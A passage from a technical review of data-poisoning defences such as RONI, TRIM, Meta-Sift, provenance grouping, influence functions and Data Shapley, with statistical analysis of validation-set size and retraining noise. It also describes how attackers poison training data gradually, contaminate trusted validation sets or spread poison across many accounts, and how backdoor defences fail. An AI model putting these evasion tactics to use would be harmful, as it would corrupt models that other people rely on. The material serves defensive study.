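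If the limit is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep switching learning off, and if it is too high, an attack can get through. Kloft and Laskov used 0.5% for a detector whose false alarm rate started at about 0.1%. They suggest holding back new traffic, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. Someone also has to determine which alarms are false. *IDSForge* (2026) assumes that operators can do this while its detector is running, so this seems reasonable to require of a network with staff to check alarms.

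A false alarm limit is closer to RONI than voting is, because the operator measures the detector's performance and acts when it gets worse. But the operator measures the combined effect of many updates, which can reveal harm too small to see in any single request. The limit also counts only false alarms, not missed attacks. That works for the centroid detector because its radius is fixed, so moving the sphere to cover an attack tends to leave some normal traffic outside, which causes false alarms. Anagram, however, can learn an attack's byte sequences without forgetting any normal ones. In the experiment with an attack in every slice, its false alarms didn't rise, so the limit would not have stopped the attack.

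Results for other detectors are mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attack on a detector that retrains periodically, using only data that raised no alert. Gradual poisoning still made the detector accept specific attacks, with little effect on the rest of the system's operation. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that poisoning an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and raises an alarm when it reproduces its input badly, worked for only a few types of attack. The autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a widely used industrial dataset.

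The harm may also last longer in some detectors than in others. When an attacker stops poisoning the centroid detector, normal traffic gradually pulls the centre back. Some newer detectors keep a store of old examples and retrain on them at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that corrupting this store once can affect every later update, so the attacker may not need to poison the data over many updates.

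## Choosing the base set, the validation set and the threshold

The smallest harm that RONI can measure depends on the size of the base set, the size of the validation set and the rejection threshold. The defender controls all three, but a more sensitive test usually requires more labelled data or rejects more honest points.

### The size of the base set

The first SpamBayes experiment used a base set of only 20 emails, which magnified the effect of adding each candidate. With a base set of 10,000, each candidate would have been 1 of 10,001 training emails.

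Averaging over several small base sets makes the results steadier, but it doesn't make the small models more like the one the defender will deploy. A point that harms a model trained on 20 emails may be harmless or even useful to one trained on 10,000. On a difficult task, the small model may not work at all. When Suciu and colleagues tried RONI on Drebin, an Android malware detector with about 545,000 input features, it often failed to find subsets of the data that produced a working model, and timed out.

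Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, measured how a point's effect fades as the base set grows. In datasets of 200 examples, they flipped the labels of a random 10% and, for each base set size, calculated the average effect on accuracy of adding each point. With small base sets, mislabelled points clearly had a worse effect than correctly labelled ones. With base sets above about 150 examples, the 95% confidence bands for the two groups overlapped in every dataset.

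The Data Shapley value, a popular score, averages a point's marginal impact over base sets of every size, including large ones where the impact is mostly noise. Kwon and Zou therefore propose giving small base sets more weight. They tested this on points mislabelled at random, and deliberate poison may be harder to find this way.

RONI does not specify how to draw the base set. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* criticises this because the choice can affect both how many bad points a test finds and how many of the points it flags are actually bad.

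### How many validation examples the test needs

Suppose an attacker adds 300 poisoned points to a training set, bringing it to about 10,000, and together they lower the model's accuracy by 6 percentage points. If each contributes equally, it lowers accuracy by 0.02 points. A validation set of 1,000 examples measures accuracy in steps of 0.1 points, or one example, so the average effect of a poisoned point is a fifth of the smallest measurable change.

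A bigger validation set measures changes in accuracy in finer steps, but the measurements are also noisy. Adding almost any training point, even a harmless one, makes the model misclassify a few validation examples it used to get right and correctly classify a few it used to get wrong. The balance between the two depends on which examples were sampled for the validation set.

To see how much this matters, let $D_i$ be $-1$ if adding the candidate makes the model lose validation example $i$, $+1$ if the model gains it, and 0 if nothing changes. The average of the $D_i$ over all $m$ validation examples is the measured marginal impact. Call the true impact $\delta$, and let $d$ be the share of examples whose correctness changes in either direction. Since $D_i^2$ is 1 when the correctness changes and 0 otherwise, its average is $d$, and the variance of $D_i$ is $d - \delta^2$. The standard error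 of the measured impact is therefore

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{m}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},$$

where the approximation works because $\delta^2$ is tiny compared with $d$.

Suppose each candidate changes the correctness of 0.2% of validation examples, so that $d$ is 0.002. For a harm of 0.02 points, or 0.0002, to equal three standard errors, the defender needs

$$m = \frac{9d}{\delta^2} = \frac{9 \times 0.002}{0.0002^2} = 450{,}000$$

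validation examples, which is 45 times the size of the training set. Even if the poison caused only losses and no gains, $d$ would be 0.0002 and the defender would still need 45,000. With 1,000 examples and $d$ at 0.002, three standard errors is about 0.4 points, so a poison would have to do about 20 times as much harm to stand out.

Testing both models on the same validation examples already reduces these figures greatly, because the many examples whose classification doesn't change cancel out. If the defender tested each model on a separate sample, and both were about 90% accurate, the same precision would take about 40 million examples per sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that testing both models on the same questions cut the number required by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of language models. The reduction is bigger for RONI because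 its two models are nearly identical.

Kotawala also distinguishes the size of an effect from the chance of detecting it. If a poison's true impact and the threshold are both exactly three standard errors, the measured impact will cross the threshold only half the time because of noise. Catching 80% of such poisons would take about 740,000 validation examples instead of 450,000.

All of this assumes that validation examples are independent, but emails from the same sender or thread tend to be misclassified together. Kotawala shows how much such dependence can matter, using MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small for the test to establish reliably. Allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

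Few defenders have close to 450,000 labelled examples to spare. *KAIROS* (2025), which compares ways to score training data, notes that validation sets are often small because labelling is expensive. LAVA, one of the methods it tested, needed 9,000 validation examples before 77% of the points it ranked in the bottom fifth were corrupted.

### Noise from retraining

Training SpamBayes twice on the same emails gives the same filter, but neural networks start from random weights and train on the data in random order. Two networks can differ a good deal even if the candidate has no effect.

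In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues repeatedly trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Its accuracy was always close to 91.7%, but any two copies disagreed on about 8% of the test images. Starting from the same settings and keeping the same data order reduced the disagreement to 3.7% on graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable, and to zero on ordinary processors.

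A disagreement doesn't always change the number of correct answers, since the two networks may give different wrong answers. But if $d$ were 0.08 instead of 0.002, a defender comparing one pair of networks would need 18 million validation examples to detect the 0.02-point harm.

Removing all the randomness probably wouldn't help much, because adding the candidate itself disturbs training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting settings, a smaller change than adding a training image, can cause as much disagreement as a completely new start. The result depends on how long training lasts.

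The defender can instead train many pairs of networks and average the results. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found that its accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so the defender would need around 1,000 pairs of networks per candidate to reduce the standard error to a third of 0.02 points.

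More validation examples would reduce the number of pairs needed, because most of the variation between runs came from luck with particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the variance of the networks' true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance of their test scores, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. That is still larger than the harm done by one poison in the example, so the defender would need about 50 pairs even with unlimited validation data.

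Something similar happens with language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It is 11 percentage points if the evaluator uses one answer per question and doesn't pair the two models' results by question. Pairing the results or averaging over many answers per question alone reduces it to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

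Retraining noise also affects scores that average over many base sets. In an experiment in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the average rank correlation under training randomness was 0.04 for Data Shapley values and 0.86 for Banzhaf values, which give every possible base set equal weight.

### Accuracy or loss

Accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. Suppose a model gives the correct label of a validation example a probability of 0.90, and adding a candidate lowers this to 0.88. The model still classifies the example correctly, so accuracy doesn't change. But its loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, rises from 0.105 to 0.128. If this happens on hundreds of validation examples, the consistent harm can show up in the loss even though accuracy stays the same.

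*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested a similar change of measure on language models. Developers often test choices on small models and hope the results hold for larger ones. Replacing scores such as accuracy with a form of loss on the correct answers made comparisons between small models better predictors of the results for larger ones on 90% of benchmarks.

Loss also has a weakness, because a few examples can dominate it. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.90 to 0.0001 on a single validation example, the total loss rises as much as it would if that probability fell from 0.90 to 0.88 on about 400 examples. One odd or mislabelled validation example could then determine whether RONI accepts a candidate. Using loss doesn't remove retraining noise either, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that their networks' probabilities also varied substantially between runs.

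The best measure depends on which errors matter. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares rankings of training points based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1 score. For a spam filter, the F1 score combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that gets flagged. The paper finds that the choice of measure can change which points look valuable, so a defender should choose one before seeing the results.

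### Setting the threshold

A natural starting point is to refuse any candidate whose measured impact is more than three standard errors below zero. If harmless points have no true effect and the noise is normally distributed, this rule refuses about 135 of every 100,000 harmless points. Moving the threshold further below zero refuses fewer harmless points but admits more poisons. The table applies different thresholds to the earlier example, with 300 poisons and 9,700 harmless points.

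| Threshold (standard errors below zero) | Harmless points refused | Poisons refused, with 100,000 validation examples | Poisons refused, with 450,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,539 | 198 | 293 |
| 2 | 221 | 84 | 252 |
| 3 | 13 | 17 | 150 |

With 100,000 validation examples, no threshold works well. A threshold of three standard errors admits 283 of the 300 poisoned points, and a threshold of one standard error rejects almost eight harmless points for every poisoned one. With 450,000 examples, a threshold of two standard errors removes most of the poisoned points and about 2% of the harmless ones.

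A defender could also try to avoid rejecting any honest points. With 10,000 candidates, keeping the chance of any false rejection below 5% requires a threshold of about 4.4 standard errors. The defender would then need nearly a million validation examples to catch half the poisons. This is probably stricter than necessary, because losing 13 honest points out of 9,700 rarely harms a model.

Real data don't follow the normal calculation very closely. The 2010 version of RONI for SpamBayes also set its threshold three standard deviations out, yet it rejected about 3% of ordinary emails, more than ten times the rate the normal distribution predicts, even allowing for its separate tests on spam and legitimate mail. Ordinary emails have real effects on a filter, some of them harmful, so their impacts vary more than sampling noise alone would predict. Measuring the impacts of known honest points,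 as the SpamBayes group did, is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

The right threshold can also change as the defender cleans the data. Suciu and colleagues found that RONI worked best when the threshold started high, to remove only the most harmful points, and was lowered in later rounds. The remaining poisons had less impact on the cleaner training set, so the original threshold would have missed them. In their tests on Drebin, detected poisons and false rejections both rose roughly in line with each reduction in the threshold. They concluded that the threshold is hard to set by hand, especially because an attacker can respond by making each point less harmful.

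### RONI and TRIM on poisoned regression data

In 2018 *Manipulating Machine Learning* tested RONI on linear regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. The models predicted the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. The paper measured performance by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and the true number.

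The attacker controlled between 4% and 20% of the training data and used optimisation to choose the poisoned points. On the house data, one attack caused a 60-fold increase in the error of ridge regression, a common form of linear regression.

The researchers ran RONI with a validation set of 50 points and averaged its results over five trials, as in the original spam experiment. They tried base sets of several sizes, starting at 25. RONI raised the error of ridge regression 18% above its level with no defence.

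The likely reason is that the poisoned points resembled honest ones and did little harm individually. The validation set may also have contributed, because it was very small and could contain poison. If the defender draws 50 points from data that are 20% poisoned, about ten of them will be poisoned. So the experiment shows that the original settings don't transfer well to regression, but it didn't test RONI with a large, clean validation set.

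The same researchers proposed a defence called TRIM, which uses no validation set and judges all the training points together:

1. Fit a regression model to the data.
2. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest errors, where $n$ is the number of honest points.
3. Fit the model again to those points, and repeat until the result stops changing.

In every test on ridge regression and a related method, TRIM kept the model's error within 1% of its level before the attack. *Manipulating Machine Learning* reports that TRIM improved on RONI by a factor of 71. TRIM was also faster, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data compared with 15.69 for RONI.

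TRIM requires the number of honest points as an input, but a real defender doesn't know it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM on 26 datasets with the defender always guessing that 14% of the data were poisoned. A modified version called iTrim, which estimates the share of poison from the data, consistently did better, especially when the true share was far from 14%. A defender using TRIM therefore has to guess the amount of poison instead of choosing a threshold, and if the guess is too high, TRIM discards honest points.

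In 2018, Suciu and colleagues tested RONI against targeted attacks on two classifiers, Drebin and one that predicted which software flaws hackers would exploit. RONI didn't correct any of the attacks in the cases where it finished running.

### When the trusted data are poisoned

In the work described so far, the validation set has mostly been clean, which is hard to guarantee when an organisation takes all its data from outsiders. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when poisoned examples get into the small trusted set that many defences rely on.

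| Defence | Poison in the trusted data | Result with clean trusted data | Result with poisoned trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Detects 99.95% of poisons | Detects 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | Scores 99.92 (guessing scores 50) | Scores 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 18.83% of the time | Backdoor works 62.67% of the time |
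| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor works 12.58% of the time | Backdoor works 81.82% of the time |
| MW-Net, which trains on badly labelled data | 20 of 100 | Model is 91.18% accurate | Model is 81.84% accurate |

MW-Net, the closest of these methods to RONI, uses performance on trusted data to decide how much weight each training example gets. It was also the least fragile. With a fifth of its trusted examples mislabelled, its model was still about 12 points more accurate than one trained with no defence. This suggests that RONI might also cope with a moderate number of random mistakes in the validation set.

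Deliberate contamination could do more damage. Suppose a poisoned candidate makes the model misclassify two correctly labelled validation examples out of 1,000. Suppose the attacker has also put two wrongly labelled examples into the validation set, and the candidate makes the model predict those wrong labels. RONI counts two losses and two gains, so it measures the candidate's marginal impact as zero.

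Poison can also corrupt the threshold. Suppose a defender measures the impacts of 50 supposedly honest examples and sets the threshold three standard deviations below the median. If the impacts are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the threshold is a drop of 0.3 points. If one of the 50 is instead a poison with an impact of −5 points, the standard deviation rises to about 0.7 and the threshold to a drop of about 2.1 points. RONI would still reject that poison, but would now admit others that lower performance by 1 or 2 points each.

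Checking the trusted data by hand only partly solves the problem. Zeng and colleagues found that people were fairly good at spotting images with the wrong label, though they missed many. When the attacker had altered the image slightly and left the label correct, people did little better than choosing at random. Existing automatic methods were also unreliable, and several did worse than random selection on some attacks.

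A model trained only on clean data tends to do badly on poisoned examples, so Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for the split of the dataset where training on one part and testing on the other gives the highest loss. It repeats this on several slightly altered copies of the data and selects the examples that look cleanest on average. None of the images it selected from CIFAR-10 were poisoned under any of 12 attacks. Even when the researchers used full knowledge of Meta-Sift to disguise the poison, none of the 1,000 images it selected were poisoned. However, the method assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned.

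Meta-Sift can reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, or roughly 2,000 images in these tests. That is plenty for the defences in the table but small for a RONI validation set. With $d$ at 0.002, three standard errors equal 0.3 points, which is 15 times the harm of each poison in the earlier example. Zeng and colleagues also suspect that their method favours especially consistent examples, so the selection might represent unusual data less well.

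More recent work suggests that the amount of trusted data can matter as well as its purity. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tested several backdoor defences that need clean data. They succeeded in 23 cases when given a guaranteed clean 5% of the training data, and in 35 when given a subset that an automatic method had separated from the entire poisoned dataset.

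### Honest data that the validation set doesn't represent

Even a validation set free of poison can lead the defender to make wrong decisions about which points to reject. Koh and colleagues called it an open question whether a small amount of trusted data could defeat attackers without also causing the defender to reject clean points that don't resemble the trusted data.

Suppose a company starts supplying pharmacies, and its staff now receive legitimate emails full of drug names. Training on one of them helps the filter recognise four more pharmacy emails in a validation set of 1,000, but also makes it miss six spam emails that advertise drugs. The marginal impact is −0.2 points, so a defender with a threshold of 0.5 points admits the email. If the validation set dates from before the company had these customers, it contains no pharmacy emails. The defender then measures only the harm,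 an impact of −0.6 points, and RONI rejects the email.

The company could avoid this by adding recent mail to the validation set. But recent mail comes from the same outsiders whose messages RONI is supposed to screen, so someone has to check it first.

Random noise in the validation data can also distort the scores. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise to only the validation examples. The training points' Data Shapley values shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive. They traced most of the shrinking to validation examples near the boundary between classes, where a small change can alter which training points are most similar. If RONI's scores behave the same way, a fixed threshold will miss more poison when the validation data are noisy. Their proposed correction largely restores the original pattern, but it uses scores from a clean version of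 the validation set, which a defender may not have.

Screening can harm rare groups even when the validation set is current and clean, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the common groups and doesn't reveal the damage. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in defences that remove outliers. One of its datasets contains photos of land birds and water birds, most on a matching background. Water birds photographed on land are rare and hard to learn, which makes them hard for such a defence to distinguish from poison. In one experiment, removing the suspected poison lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group from 55% to 41%.

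These defences don't measure marginal impact, so the result doesn't directly apply to RONI. An outlier test might discard an unusual photo that RONI would keep because it did no harm to the rest. But if the photo helped the model with water birds on land and slightly hurt it on common photos, overall accuracy would give the harm far more weight.

A defender who knows which groups matter can measure the impact on each one separately, as the later SpamBayes test did for spam and legitimate mail. The defender can then see the benefit to a rare group, but the estimate is much less precise. If a group makes up 1% of the validation set, its standard error is about ten times as large as for the whole set, so the defender would need to collect many more examples of it.

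## The cost of retraining and cheaper estimates of a point's impact

RONI trains at least one new model for every candidate. With $N$ candidates and $k$ trials each, a defender who reuses the same $k$ base sets must train $Nk$ models with a candidate and $k$ without one. For 10,000 candidates and five trials, that is 50,005 models. Drawing fresh base sets for each candidate nearly doubles the number.

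If one training takes 10 milliseconds, the whole screen takes about eight minutes. If it takes an hour, the screen takes 5.7 years on one machine, or three weeks on a hundred. Screening time therefore hardly matters for small models. On the health-care data in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, RONI finished in 14.8 seconds. Neural networks are slower to train, and they also need more trials because retraining is noisy. The earlier CIFAR-10 example needed about 1,000 pairs of networks per candidate. For 10,000 candidates, that means 10 million trainings, or 19 years at a minute each.

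Filters that only count words avoid most of the work of retraining. To add a spam email with 300 different words to SpamBayes, the defender adds 1 to the number of spam emails and 1 to the spam count of each of the 300 words. Subtracting the same numbers restores the old filter. Both updates give exactly the filter that training from scratch would. The same method works for naive Bayes classifiers in general, which also learn by counting.

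Each candidate still requires classifying the validation set again. With 10,000 candidates and the 450,000 validation examples from the earlier calculation, one trial requires 4.5 billion classifications, which would take 12.5 hours at 10 microseconds each. That is tolerable, but other kinds of model need a shortcut.

### Testing many points at once

The simplest shortcut is to add candidates in batches. Testing 10,000 candidates in batches of 100 takes 100 trainings per trial instead of 10,000. But if 1% of the candidates are poison, scattered at random, the chance that a batch contains none is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A defender who rejects every batch that contains poison would lose about 6,240 of the 9,900 honest points along with the 100 poisoned ones.

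A batch can also pass the screen with poison in it. Suppose each clean point raises accuracy by 0.001 percentage points and each poisoned point lowers it by 0.02. A batch of 99 clean points and one poisoned point then raises accuracy by 0.079 percentage points, so it is accepted.

The defender could repeatedly split each bad batch in half and test the halves. This saves honest data, but after about seven rounds the defender is testing single points again, and the harm from one point may still be too small for RONI to measure. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, which calls RONI sample-inefficient, instead borrows a method from medical trials. It treats including a data source as a treatment and estimates the effect by training on random subsets, so one training run provides evidence about many sources.

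Batches work much better if the poison is concentrated in a few of them. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes grouping data by provenance, the record of where each point came from. A group might be all the data from one sensor, Twitter account or credit card. An attacker can usually take over only some sources, so most groups should be clean and a few should be full of poison. The method relies on records that the attacker can't forge.

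Harm is also easier to measure when the poisons are concentrated in one source. If 100 poisons each lower accuracy by 0.02 points and their effects add up, removing their source raises accuracy by 2 points. Even if the share of validation examples whose correctness changes also rises a hundredfold, from 0.2% to 20%, the defender needs only 4,500 validation examples instead of 450,000.

For each source, Baracaldo and colleagues train one model on all the untrusted data and another without that source. If the second model does better on a trusted validation set, they permanently remove the source. This takes about one training run per source, and because the models are retrained, it directly measures the joint effect of the source's points. RONI tests one point at a time, so it never measures that effect.

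They compared the method with the calibrated 2010 version of RONI, run with a base set of 20 points, 100 validation points, 50 calibration points and ten trials. One attack took honest points from an artificial two-class dataset, flipped their labels and moved their features towards the other class. In the experiment below, each device contributed 50 points, and compromised devices sent only poisoned points. The numbers are the final model's accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

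| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Provenance | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Provenance helped most when the attack was heavy. When only 10% of devices were compromised, it did worse than having no defence, probably because the method has no rejection threshold. It removes a source after any measured improvement, however small, so noise alone can make it discard an honest device and all its data. The 83.3% in the fourth row may be partly luck, because in a similar experiment with 100 points per device, neither defence helped once half the devices were compromised.

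The amount of trusted data also mattered. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the provenance method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and came close to removing all the poison at 280. RONI did poorly with every amount of trusted data. In a second attack, on a handwritten digit classifier, RONI began to help at 120 trusted points, while the provenance method already helped a lot at 90.

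Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version that needs no trusted data. It puts half of each source's data in the training set and half in the evaluation set. When it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both sets, so that poisoned data can't affect its own evaluation. In a small simulation, removing one source's poison from the training set moved the model's cutoff from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained that source's poison. Removing the poison from the evaluation set as well raised measured accuracy to 93%.

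Either version could fail against an attacker who opens thousands of accounts and sends one poisoned point from each. Each source then contributes a single point, so the defender needs as much retraining as RONI and is no more sensitive to poison. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates a point's impact from a model the defender has already trained. The idea dates to the 1970s in statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

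Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss over $n$ examples for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now add the candidate $x$ to the training loss with a small weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(x, \theta)$, where $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on the candidate. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

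$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(x, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is close to $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla R$ is also zero. Near there, $\nabla R$ changes at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Ignoring terms much smaller than $\epsilon$ gives

$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(x, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \hat\theta).$$

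To turn the change in parameters into a change in the average validation loss $L_V$, multiply by the gradient of $L_V$. The influence of the candidate is the resulting change per unit of weight:

$$I(x) = -\nabla L_V(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \hat\theta).$$

Adding a new example $x$ to $n$ existing ones is equivalent to giving it a weight of $1/n$, so it should change the validation loss by about $I(x)/n$. A positive influence means the example raises the loss. If performance is the negative of the validation loss, the marginal impact is about $-I(x)/n$, and the defender rejects $x$ when $I(x)/n$ is greater than $\tau$.

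Sign conventions for influence scores differ. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) adds a minus sign, so a positive score marks a training example that supports the model's prediction. A defender who confused the conventions would discard helpful points and keep harmful ones.

The candidate's gradient shows in which direction, and how strongly, training on that point would move the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other training data limits movement in that direction, and the validation gradient shows whether the resulting movement would increase validation loss.

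A model with one parameter shows when the estimate is accurate. Suppose the model predicts the same number for everything, its loss is half the squared error, and its ten training points average 0. The candidate is 11 and the only validation point is −1. Here $H$ is 1, the validation gradient is 1 and the candidate's gradient is −11, so the influence is 11 and the predicted rise in validation loss is 11/10, or 1.1. Adding the candidate actually moves the average, which is the model's prediction, to 1 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2, a rise of 1.5. With 1,000 training points, the predicted rise is 0.0110 and the true one is 0.01105. The formula is accurate when one point changes the model only slightly, but RONI has the most trouble measuring such small changes.

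The estimate also takes little computation. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. They calculate $H^{-1}\nabla L_V$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The defender does this once for the whole validation set, and after that each candidate needs only its own gradient and one dot product. Scoring 10,000 candidates therefore takes one trained model and some passes through the data, instead of 10,000 training runs.

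Influence functions can also estimate effects that RONI doesn't measure, such as a point's effect on one chosen prediction. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then ranked each training email by its influence on the model's loss on that same email. This ranking requires no validation set. Checking emails in that order uncovered the wrong labels faster than starting with the emails the model fitted worst.

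On a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of digits, the predicted changes closely matched the changes after removing a point and retraining. However, the derivation assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition, because developers stop training early and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Downward curvature can make estimates that use $H^{-1}$ badly wrong. The usual fix is to add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian. With damping, the estimates for a small network still correlated at 0.86 with the real changes. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, which avoids much of the retraining noise that affects RONI.

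The loss also has to be smooth. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, use a loss with a sharp corner, so the formula greatly overestimated the changes. Calculating the influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss brought the correlation to 0.95. Accuracy changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so a defender using influence functions has to measure harm by the loss.

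Coordinated poisons pose another problem, since a group of points can change the model too much for an estimate that assumes tiny changes to be accurate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term to the approximation for groups. In linear models, this brought the estimates closer to the measured effects.

### Data Shapley values

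RONI and influence functions both measure a point's impact on one kind of base set. The Data Shapley value averages it over all of them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed it as a fair way to value individual data points, borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. They don't suggest paying people exactly what their data score. For a dataset $D$ of $N$ points, the value of point $i$ is

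$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{P_V(S \cup \{i\}) - P_V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the base sets of a given size, so the formula averages a point's marginal impact over the sets of each size and then across sizes. The values of all the points add up to the difference in performance between a model trained on all of them and one trained on none.

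The toy spam filter shows why this can help. Suppose two spam emails with 4 exclamation marks arrive, and every base set includes the six original emails. Either new email alone lowers accuracy by 0.15, and adding the second does no further harm. If both are in the training data, removing one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders of arrival and gives each email −0.075. It also gives each −0.075 if the harm of 0.15 appears only when both are present, although RONI would then measure zero for both.

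An exact calculation requires a model for every subset of the data, and 10,000 points have $2^{10{,}000}$ subsets. The usual substitute is to put the points in a random order, add them one at a time, record how performance changes after each, and average over many orders. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a bound on the number of orders needed. To get every value within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to sample

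$$T = \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

orders, where $r$ is the range of possible marginal impacts. With 10,000 points, a range of 1, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 64,500 orders. Each takes 10,000 trainings, so the total is 645 million. The bound is cautious and fewer orders may do in practice, but an error of one point is still 50 times the harm of each poison in the earlier example. So a full Shapley calculation can cost far more than RONI.

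Ghorbani and Zou use two approximations. The first adds points in a random order, stops once performance is close to that of the full dataset, and counts the impact of the remaining points in that order as zero. This avoids most of the training runs on large sets, but it also ignores any harm that appears only with a large base set. The second trains a network on each point once, in the random order, and checks performance after every step. Each order then requires one pass through the data plus 10,000 evaluations.

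They tested the values on three datasets with wrong labels, including 3,000 emails for a naive Bayes spam filter, 600 of them mislabelled. Checking points in order from the lowest value found the errors fastest in all three. Ranking points by the effect of removing each one from the full dataset worked reasonably well on one dataset, but about as well as random checking on the other two, including the spam emails. In another test, they collected 1,155 images of skin lesions from a web search and scored them against images taken by experts. They then deleted the images with negative values and gave more weight to those with the highest values. Accuracy on separate expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

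A Shapley value comes from real retraining if the defender trains each model fully, but it doesn't predict the effect of adding the point to one particular training set. A point could harm models trained on small subsets, help the final model, and still have a negative value. Retraining noise is also a problem, as the near-zero rank correlation in the *Data Banzhaf* experiment showed.

For one type of model, Jia and colleagues found an exact and fast method. A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier does no training. It stores the examples and labels a new input according to the $K$ stored examples most similar to it. They define performance on a validation example as the share of its $K$ neighbours that have the correct label. Sort the $N$ training points by distance from the validation example, with point 1 the nearest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if point $i$ has the correct label and 0 if not. Start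 with the furthest point and work inwards:

$$\phi_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}.$$

This works because points $i$ and $i+1$ are adjacent in the ranking. Replacing one with the other changes performance only if their labels differ and the base set has fewer than $K$ points nearer than both. The change is then exactly $1/K$, and the last fraction accounts for how often this happens.

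Suppose $K$ is 1 and the validation example is a spam email. The nearest training email is wrongly labelled legitimate, and the next two are labelled spam. The furthest has a value of 1/3, and so does the middle one, because it has the same label. The nearest has a value of 1/3 − 1, or −2/3. The three values add up to 0, as they should, because the mislabelled email makes the full classifier get the validation example wrong.

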